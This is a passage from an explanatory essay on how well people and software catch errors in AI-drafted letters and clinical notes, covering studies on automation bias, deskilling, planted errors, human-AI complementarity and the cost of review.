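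One remedy is to tell people where the tool fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this on 225 people recruited online in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with notes on the kinds of item the AI got wrong. One note gave the AI's accuracy on one kind of item as 20%.

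The AI was simulated, which let the researchers choose its errors in advance. Everyone who used it was told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of the ten items with notes.

Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved error-checking in all three tasks, but their results support a much narrower claim. People with the notes were more accurate overall than people working alone in two of the tasks. They were not significantly more accurate overall, in any task, than people who had the AI without the notes. The notes clearly helped people correct the AI only on items involving two similar woodpecker species. On those items, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI, and the notes removed that harm.

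With the fake reviews, the notes made no measurable difference on the items they described. People knew that the AI was probably wrong but apparently didn't know whether to overrule it. There were only two possible answers, so they could have reversed the AI's answer whenever its accuracy was 20% and been right 80% of the time. Unaided, people got only about 56% of the reviews right, so they had little ability to judge the reviews themselves.

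Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed smaller benefits. Still, it suggests that knowing a tool's weaknesses helps most when the reviewer can work out the right answer. For example, a pharmacist warned that the software restarts old medicines can read the prescriptions and correct the letter, while an administrator given the same warning may only be able to pass the letter on.

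Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such notes short, limiting them to common or serious failures and making clear what the reader should do. Otherwise people stop reading them. Someone also has to rewrite them when the supplier updates the model.

### Writing expert knowledge into tests

Specialists can also contribute before anyone uses the tool. For the discharge letters, a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a GP could write a test record in which a patient's ramipril is stopped. They would add a reference answer with the facts the letter must contain: the medicine stopped, the reason, and a blood test in a week. They would also list prohibited outputs, such as an instruction to continue ramipril or a dose that isn't in the record. Whenever the tool changes, the hospital's software could draft a letter from this record and check it against the reference answer and the prohibited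 outputs.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with "golden" queries to test factual accuracy and separate tests for harmful advice. Zhou counts an answer as faulty if it omits a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary. That definition covers the missing blood test, but it also means the tests can't be better than the expert who writes them.

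Repeating the tests is important because a tool's behaviour can change even when nobody at the hospital has touched it. The supplier may release a new version of the model, or someone may update the documents it retrieves, so passing a test in March is weak evidence of how the tool performs in October.

This is the best argument for having experts build tests instead of reading letters. An hour spent on the ramipril case could prevent the same error in thousands of letters, whereas an hour of review protects only the letters reviewed. But a tool can pass every test and still fail on a combination of illnesses that the tests don't include. Zhou's framework is a proposal with one case study, an assistant in clinical research software, so it doesn't show how many errors such tests prevent.

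Expert time is the other limit. The NASA sessions took two hours for 12 answers, or ten minutes each. At that pace, judging 1,000 trial letters would take about 167 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work for a specialist. Reference answers reduce this time because software can do some of the marking, but someone still has to write them and judge letters that are correct but worded unexpectedly.

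A single specialist may not be enough either. In the NASA study, some experts wanted full technical detail and others called the same level of detail verbose. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which only 28% of studies with human evaluation of machine-written text used subject experts, though that doesn't prove experts were unavailable.

### Whether using AI erodes the skill

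Specialists learned their subject by doing the work themselves. If they now mostly correct drafts, they could gradually lose the skill that makes their corrections useful. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software was switched on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000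 colonoscopies.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

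The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The Polish team replied to its critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study. The team described its work as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials.

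In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since found no such loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
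|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after using AI as before. AI helped them while they used it but had no clear lasting effect on their performance.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between AI days and unaided days when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. The fall in Poland could come from a temporary habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something. Pedersen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, which fits that explanation.

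The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Two of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The trial ran for years, so trainees could have improved through practice, and that improvement could have hidden some harm caused by AI.

Some evidence even suggests that learning with AI helps. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. But the study used past records from only six doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

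None of these studies involved written drafts, which could matter most for trainees. A trainee who uses colonoscopy software still examines the whole bowel herself, but one who starts from a finished discharge letter may never have to ask what the GP needs to know. If so, she would learn to correct sentences without learning to notice when the letter leaves out a blood test. That is plausible, but the colonoscopy results can't confirm it.

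### Unaided practice and planted errors

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who use AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as they can still cope when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the AI turned off, and that their performance be measured separately with and without it. This proposal is sensible but has not been tested.

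Turning the software off some of the time may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, but they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. If AI did cause the fall, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback. For example, a doctor could write one discharge letter a week from the record alone and then compare it with a colleague's.

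Planted errors measure whether reviewers are still catching mistakes in their ordinary work. Airports test baggage screeners the same way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells her it was a test.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer reads 1,000 letters a month and managers plant errors in 20 of them. If she catches 12, her detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With the same rate over five months and 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. Managers therefore shouldn't judge anyone on a single month, though they could combine the results of a whole team.

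Planted errors can also show which competence a doctor lacks. The hospital could test knowledge of the subject with a letter that omits a necessary blood test, knowledge of the tool with one that restarts a stopped medicine, and the ability to trace claims with one that cites an outdated list. It could also record whether a doctor who marks an error stops the letter. If she often notices errors but sends the letters anyway, the problem is more likely her standing or workload than her knowledge.

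The main weakness of planting errors is that people plant the kinds they already know about, so reviewers may do worse on new kinds. The experiments on AI drafts also planted errors in simulations, so they don't show whether doing this in everyday work keeps reviewers alert.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

An insurer could test much of this itself. It would randomly divide its letters between claims specialists and general staff with AI training, and give half of each group an expert-written checklist and expert notes on the tool's failures. About 2% of the letters would contain an error, as in ordinary work, and some of the errors would be omissions. The insurer would then compare how many faulty letters each group caught, how many sound ones it held up and how long its reviews took.

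To distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%, each of the four groups would need about 150 faulty letters, which means 7,500 letters per group and 30,000 in total, or three months of the insurer's output. The total would be somewhat higher in practice because results from the same reviewer tend to be alike.

Measuring loss of skill requires a longer trial. The insurer could randomly assign new staff to spend six months writing letters themselves, correcting AI drafts, or alternating between the two. It would then test everyone without AI, and retest them after a few more months of unaided work to see whether any loss was temporary.

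If general staff with the checklist caught as many errors as the specialists, including omissions, the insurer could move most of its specialists from reviewing letters to writing tests. If general staff caught as many wrong figures but missed the omissions, the insurer would still need specialists to read the letters in which a missing fact could do serious harm.

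## Whether a person and software together catch more than either alone

When specialists and software both check the insurer's letters, they catch more errors than either would alone in some arrangements and fewer in others. Much depends on who can stop a letter and on whether the specialist and the software miss errors in the same letters.

### Six ways to check a month's letters

In the earlier example, 200 of the insurer's 10,000 letters are faulty. The stricter check catches 80% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of the faulty letters she reads. That figure is also invented, and it is well above the physicians' catch rate for AI-drafted replies to patients.

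If the software holds every letter it flags, with no human review, it misses 40 faulty letters and holds 980 sound ones. If the reviewer reads all 10,000 letters without software, the reviewer misses 80 faulty ones.

Managers may want her to read only the 1,140 flagged letters and release the ones she thinks are sound. She catches 96 of the 160 faulty letters among them and releases the other 64. Together with the 40 that the software missed, 104 faulty letters escape, which is more than either check lets through alone. Her review releases sound letters that the software stopped, but it can't reduce the number of escapes because she doesn't read the letters that the software passed, and each faulty letter she releases adds to that number.

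A flag might make her read more carefully. If it raises her detection rate to 90%, 56 faulty letters still go undetected. She would have to catch 75% of the flagged faulty letters to match the 60% she catches by reading everything.

Now suppose that both check every letter and either can stop it, and that someone then settles every flag correctly. The only faulty letters that escape are those that both miss:

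escapes = faulty letters × software's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on what the software missed

If she catches 60% of the letters the software missed, the same rate as for the others, she and the software both miss 200 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 letters. If she catches only 20% of the letters it missed, they both miss 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32.

| Arrangement | Letters a person reads | Faulty letters that escape |
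|---|---|---|
| Software holds every letter it flags | 0 | 40 |
| Reviewer reads everything without software | 10,000 | 80 |
| Reviewer reads only flagged letters | 1,140 | 104 |
| The same, but flags raise her detection rate to 90% | 1,140 | 56 |
| Both check everything, with unrelated misses | 10,000 | 16 |
| Both check everything, but she catches only 20% of what the software missed | 10,000 | 32 |

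The same software and reviewer, who recognises 60% of faulty letters, can therefore let through 104 faulty letters if a letter stops only when both object, or 16 if it stops when either does. Adding more checks doesn't necessarily help. If both had to object, and a manager who also recognised 60% of faulty letters could overrule the reviewer's objections, 142 would get through.

The figure of 16 also assumes that whoever checks the flagged letters makes no mistakes. Most of the software's flags are false alarms, so that person will get used to clearing letters. If they wrongly clear 10% of the 160 faulty letters that were flagged, another 16 will be missed, doubling the total to 32.

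### When both miss the same letters

A reviewer and a program can miss the same letters without influencing each other, for example because both check the excess against last year's schedule. Some errors are also harder than others for any checker. Suppose half of the 200 faulty letters are easy and half are hard. The software catches 98% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, while the reviewer catches 90% and 30%. Their overall rates are still 80% and 60%, and within each half their misses are unrelated. But both miss about 27 letters, nearly all of them hard, instead of 16.

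The reviewer and the software can also catch fewer of the same errors than chance would predict. Suppose 160 of the letters contain a false figure and 40 leave out something important, and the software catches every false figure but no omissions. A reviewer who catches 84 of the false figures and 36 of the omissions still catches 60% overall, yet the two together miss only four letters. This is the best argument for giving people and software different work.

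In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of people and models overlap. They used 3,957 items from eight sets of test questions, such as whether an AI system's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. Usually three online workers answered each item. Their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

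The researchers measure the overlap as a correlation, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. On held-out items, it was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The insurer's misses happen to have the same correlation of 0.41 in the case where 32 letters escape. If the insurer replaced the reviewer with a second model that also caught 60% of faulty letters but had a correlation of 0.60 with the first, 39 or 40 letters would escape, and the second model would have added almost nothing. The study's correlation covers right and wrong answers of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to letters. Still, it suggests that a person is a better choice than another model for the second check.

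That advantage shrinks when people see the model's answers first. In one condition, the workers saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They made up for most of this by doing better where Sonnet was right.

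If the insurer's reviewers had those rates on the 40 letters that the software missed, they would also miss about 25 of them when reading unaided and 32 when they saw the software's answers. An insurer that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice the difference.

When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. Picking at random would have worked better. The workers weren't just deferring to Sonnet's first choice, because the screen didn't show which answer that was. The wrong answer probably convinced them for much the same reasons that Sonnet chose it.

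The comparison wasn't randomised, and the researchers don't claim that the assistance caused the change. They also chose tasks that models do badly and didn't recruit specialists. But the result fits the experiment in which experienced radiologists followed false suggestions about mammograms.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

An insurer can't have specialists read everything, so it may ask them to read only the letters on which the software is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this approach on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The errors occurred naturally. Software searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority result, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that result.

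The software was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several workers on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the software's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the workers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the software's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

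The gain rose further, bringing the combination to 91.3%, when workers also saw evidence the software had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the researchers added the reasoning and verdict, workers did significantly worse on sentences the software had misjudged. The evidence alone did not measurably harm them on those sentences, and it helped them on the ones the software had judged correctly. For the insurer, that means showing the reviewer the current policy schedule instead of a message that the excess looks correct.

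This is among the best evidence that a combination can beat both of its parts, but the gain was limited by which sentences the workers saw. By the study's figures, the software made about 236 mistakes, and workers in the combination never saw about 125 of them because the software was confident about those sentences. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so a new batch would probably show a smaller gain.

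Shi and colleagues had less success with routing. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of assistance. On average, the best routing rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than whichever was better alone, the model or the people. An ideal rule, which always picked a right answer if either had one, would have gained more than ten points. Their items were harder, and the models' confidence predicted only moderately well whether they were right. An insurer therefore has to test whether its software reports lower confidence on faulty letters before using that confidence to decide which letters people read.

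### Combinations against the better of the two

These results are typical of a much larger literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper converted the differences to Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

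On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that reports only that its staff do better with AI may therefore have missed that the AI would have done better alone.

Whether combining people and AI helped or hurt depended largely on which was better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

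The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described earlier, shows both outcomes. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both tasks. On hotel reviews, which people judged poorly without help, people and the AI together reached only 69%. On birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled results can't confirm it.

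In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The negative average therefore mostly reflects that arrangement, which is similar to the insurer's, where the reviewer can clear the software's flags. It isn't evidence that a combination fails when either the person or the software can stop a letter. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their results were slightly positive on average (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts.

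### How far those experiments apply to AI drafts

About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and most of the AI systems didn't generate text. Tasks in which people created something had a more promising average (g = 0.19), but it was not clearly different from zero and came from only 34 results. Reviewing a letter is closer to the decision tasks, where combinations did worse, because the reviewer chooses whether to send it. The average for creation tasks therefore shouldn't be applied to reviewing, even though a letter is something people create.

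In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked only at generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

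AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. The researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors, the same problem the insurer has with a second judge model. Still, the results agree with the earlier analysis, so it is hard to dismiss the negative average as specific to older AI.

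The new analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports dividing the work, but the experiments that divided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Both analyses pooled tasks that went well beyond checking, so the insurer can't get a detection rate from either.

### People who never learn the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 analysis is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 items and no practice. Only ten papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

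| Conditions | Average g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations seem to do harm when people get no feedback. With feedback, people may learn which explanations tend to come with wrong answers. But the last row rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so those that provided it may have had better results for another reason.

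The insurer's reviewers work in the less favourable conditions. If one of them approves a letter with the wrong excess, she normally hears nothing unless the policyholder complains, perhaps months later. Managers could tell her what the audit found in the letters she approved.

In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals. This raises average accuracy, but a reviewer who learns mainly to agree with the software will catch fewer of the errors it misses. Feedback on those errors should help her more than a monthly accuracy score.

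The kind of help that is useful can also change as workers gain experience. In a later round of the DeepMind study, the pool of workers was more experienced, and individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the software's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made workers less accurate. An insurer that tests its screen on new staff should test it again a year later, when they have more experience.

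### Warning lights for physicians

Software can indicate how much to trust a draft without offering its own answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted as a preprint. It followed the 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which faulty advice misled trained physicians. This time, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

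Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

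Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging because an indicator light is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to do the work twice. However, the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small.

The trial can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, because everyone who saw one saw the other. The figure alone might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation. The light could have helped them find the faulty ones, but the published abstract doesn't report how often the light was red for faulty recommendations or for sound ones.

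The registered plan also names the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations that the physicians were reading, so only two of the three ratings came from other models. GPT-5.1 might well approve its own mistakes, although it was less likely to approve errors that the researchers had inserted. The light could therefore work less well on errors that GPT-5.1 made itself.

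The trial compared physicians who had advice and cues with physicians who had advice but no cues. It had no group working without AI, and it didn't test having the software withhold every recommendation with a red light. It therefore shows that cues can improve the combination of physician and software, but not that the combination does better than either alone. Half of the advice in the trial was also faulty. If errors were as rare as the insurer's, most red lights could be false alarms, and reviewers might soon ignore them.

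### Expert knowledge inside the software

In the combinations described so far, a person judges each case, but experts can also decide in advance what the software looks for. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tried this on answers from mental-health chatbots in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers labelled 4,418 answers and found hallucinations in 87 of them (2%), the same share as in the insurer's letters.

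A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how badly each answer hallucinated and caught 9% of the hallucinations. The researchers then had a language model score each answer on narrower questions based on what experts look for: whether the answer contradicts itself, whether it names a medicine that seems not to exist, and whether its tone is professional. A classifier, which is a simpler program, learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each score. This combination caught 67% of the hallucinations, with an F1 score of 0.717, compared with 0.169 for the judge.

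The improvement on omissions was much smaller, from about 0.59 to 0.64. The omissions included failures to mention a helpline to people in crisis, which are probably the most important errors to catch.

The study's other results cast doubt on how much the expert questions contributed. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, had an F1 score of 0.661. Another used a model's single estimate of whether an answer was false, plus basic statistics such as length, and scored 0.727, slightly above the version with expert questions. All the successful versions were trained on answers that people had labelled.

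The researchers also asked three leading models of the time to score the answers. Combining the models by majority vote gave an F1 score of 0.370, but combining them with a classifier trained on their scores gave 0.729.

About half of the answers in the main comparison were faulty. If 2% were faulty instead, only around 7% of the expert-informed version's flags would be right, by the false-alarm calculation described earlier. The researchers compare that version's F1 score with an average of 0.536 for individual annotators, but they had first excluded annotators who scored below 0.2. Nobody reviewed answers alongside the software, so the study supports using expert labels to build a check but doesn't show what a live reviewer would add.

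### Testing all three on the same letters

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. She recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination. The DeepMind study came close to this comparison for single sentences, but it used online workers instead of specialists.

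The insurer could run the comparison on letters its model had drafted, with their original errors, because the choice of planted errors could favour either the software or the people. A panel would first check every letter from scratch against the file, the policy and the law. The panel would miss some errors, so all the measured detection rates would be somewhat too high.

The software would then check each letter, and two specialists would read it separately. One would see only the letter and the file, while the other would also see the software's flags. The insurer would assign letters to specialists at random and record which faulty letters each specialist missed, how many sound ones each stopped and how long the reading took. It could then work out which faulty letters would have been sent with software alone, with a reviewer alone and with both.

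The faulty letters that the software passes are the most informative, but there are few of them. The insurer would need about 80 to distinguish a reviewer who catches 40% of them from one who catches 20%. If 2% of letters are faulty and the software misses one in five of those, finding 80 would take 20,000 letters, or two months' output.

If the insurer counts only the errors that get through, a reviewer who can stop extra letters will always seem to help, since stopping every letter would bring that count to zero. The insurer should therefore also make the software stricter until it stops as many correct letters as the software and reviewer do together, then compare the two again. If the stricter software lets through no more errors, changing its settings works at least as well as adding the reviewer.

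If adding the reviewer does help, the insurer can use the two specialists' results to decide when she should see the software's flags. Suppose specialists who read unaided catch 40% of the software's misses and those who see its flags catch 20%. The insurer should then hide the flags until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, and stop the letter if either she or the software flags it.

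## Whether organisations can afford the checks and carry them out

Reviewers who must record their own decision on every letter before seeing the software's flags have to read all 10,000 letters. At six minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about seven people. Reading only the 1,140 letters that the stricter check flags takes 114 hours, but then nobody reads the 40 faulty letters that the software passed.

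People who favour software can object that 1,000 hours of reading may use up most of the time the insurer saved by drafting with AI, while those who favour expert review can reply that the insurer saved some of that time by not checking the letters. Whether an expert should read a given letter depends mostly on how much harm an error in it would do.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when

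chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of the review

Suppose a six-minute review costs the insurer £5, and the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty letters she reads. If 2% of all letters are faulty, reviewing every letter pays when the average error does more than about £417 of harm (5 ÷ 0.012). If 14% of flagged letters are faulty, reviewing only those pays when the average error does more than about £60 of harm (5 ÷ 0.084).

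| Letters reviewed | Hours | Cost | Faulty letters caught | Harm per error at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | £50,000 | 120 | £417 |
| The 1,140 flagged | 114 | £5,700 | 96 | £59 |
| The 8,860 passed | 886 | £44,300 | 24 | £1,846 |

The last row is the relevant one for an insurer that already reviews flagged letters and is deciding whether to read the rest. Reading the rest would cost £44,300 a month and catch 24 more faulty letters. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the faulty letters that the software missed, she finds eight, at about £5,500 each. The £417 average makes full review look cheap because it includes the flagged letters, where most of the errors are.

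The £59 figure is based on the assumption that a flagged letter would go out if nobody reviewed it. If the software holds flagged letters instead, it has already prevented the harm, and the benefit of paying the reviewer £5 is that she releases the 980 sound ones.

The simple rule also leaves out the reviewer's false alarms. If she wrongly stops 5% of sound letters and each false alarm costs £10 to sort out, the threshold for reviewing everything rises from £417 to about £460.

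Few letters are average, though. If a letter refuses a £20,000 claim and there is a 2% chance that the refusal is wrong, a £5 review prevents an expected £240 of harm. If an acknowledgement has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a £20 mistake, the same review prevents about a penny's worth. An insurer that uses one threshold for both will review too many acknowledgements or too few refusals.

### When writing without AI is cheaper

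A claims handler has to read the file before she can write a letter or properly check an AI draft, so AI saves her only the writing time. Suppose she takes ten minutes to read the file and write the letter herself, or six minutes to check a draft. AI saves her four minutes when the draft is usable. When it isn't, she has spent six minutes checking it and still has to write the letter. On these figures, writing without AI is quicker if she has to start again on more than 40% of drafts.

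The review described earlier, in which she writes down her own answers before reading the draft, could easily take ten minutes. AI would then save no time, even if every draft were sound.

Whether AI saves money can also depend on errors. If the reviewer reads everything and catches 60% of the 200 faulty letters, 80 still go out. If staff writing by hand would send out only 40 faulty letters, drafting with AI saves 667 hours, worth about £33,000, but adds 40 faulty letters. Writing by hand is then cheaper if each faulty letter does more than about £830 of harm. If staff would send out 100 faulty letters, AI with full review is both quicker and more accurate. The insurer can't make this comparison until it has checked a sample of letters that people wrote without AI.

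### How long verification takes

The six minutes is an assumption, and measurements that could replace it seem scarce. The Dartmouth analysis of patient messages mentioned earlier estimated how much a physician would have to edit each draft. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts were often too long or failed to ask the necessary question. When a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux medicine complained of persistent nausea, one draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

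The Dartmouth team also trained models on a mixture of physicians' and AI replies, which reduced the estimated editing by 26%. But the team hasn't yet measured editing time, and editing is a poor guide to how long checking takes, because reviewers also have to check the drafts that turn out to need no edits. At the insurer, reviewers spend about 98% of their full-review time on sound letters.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that physicians took a median of 38 seconds per note to enter their ratings in a survey. This does not include the time a physician needs to check a note. The experts in the NASA study spent about ten minutes on each answer, but they were also commenting aloud and working through a long checklist.

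An insurer would do better to time its own reviewers. If a letter takes them 12 minutes instead of six, the review hours and the break-even figures double.

### A pilot with physicians' notes

Even when a review pays for itself, someone still has to carry it out. Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, in July and August 2024. Software listened to consultations and drafted the clinic notes, which physicians were responsible for reviewing and approving. The 31 volunteers produced 7,545 notes this way.

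The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for four kinds of problem and rated the harm each problem could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Problem in the draft | Share of notes | Notes with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 1.1% | 2 |

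Some drafts had more than one problem, and 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error. One wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes, another included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and a third left out a scan that the physician had discussed.

At that rate, review is easy to justify. Suppose it costs $20 of a physician's time and catches only a third of the serious errors, the same share of errors that physicians caught in the experiment with replies to patients. Review is then worth the cost if a serious error does more than about $1,100 of harm on average, and a wrong diagnosis in a medical record could plausibly do much more.

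The true error rate could be higher than 5.3% because the physicians assessed drafts about their own patients, and errors they tend to overlook would not appear in the survey. The ratings were also subjective, and physicians who volunteer to try new software may not be typical.

The company that supplied the software also measured how many words the physicians changed, but it could provide this for only 960 individual notes. Physicians left 143 of those (14.9%) exactly as the software wrote them. These unchanged notes do not show that physicians approved drafts without reading them, because 68% of the assessed drafts had a perfect quality score and careful physicians would be expected to leave many notes alone. Physicians changed something in the other 85%, presumably including many notes that had no error worth reporting.

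The number of words a physician changes doesn't show whether she caught the errors in a note. She may read the whole note and find nothing to change, or she may shorten one paragraph and miss a wrong dose in the next, as some physicians did with the replies to patients. Taylor and colleagues didn't match the edits to the errors. If the 143 unedited notes had the same error rate as the assessed ones, about eight of them carried a potentially serious error into a patient's record, but if physicians left only sound notes unedited, the number was close to zero. A hospital could estimate how many of its unedited notes contain errors by comparing a sample of them with the recordings.

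The pilot has clearer evidence of people agreeing to do a check and not finishing it. All the physicians had agreed to assess draft notes, and the researchers asked each of them for 20 assessments. Despite repeated reminders, the median physician completed 11, and the total was 57% of the number requested. The assessments were extra work for research, so the shortfall doesn't show that the physicians skipped their ordinary reviews. But they fell short even though they had volunteered and the survey form took well under a minute to fill in.

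### References to papers that don't exist

Checking whether a reference exists takes far less judgement than checking a clinic note, so references are a good test of whether people do even the easy checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology.

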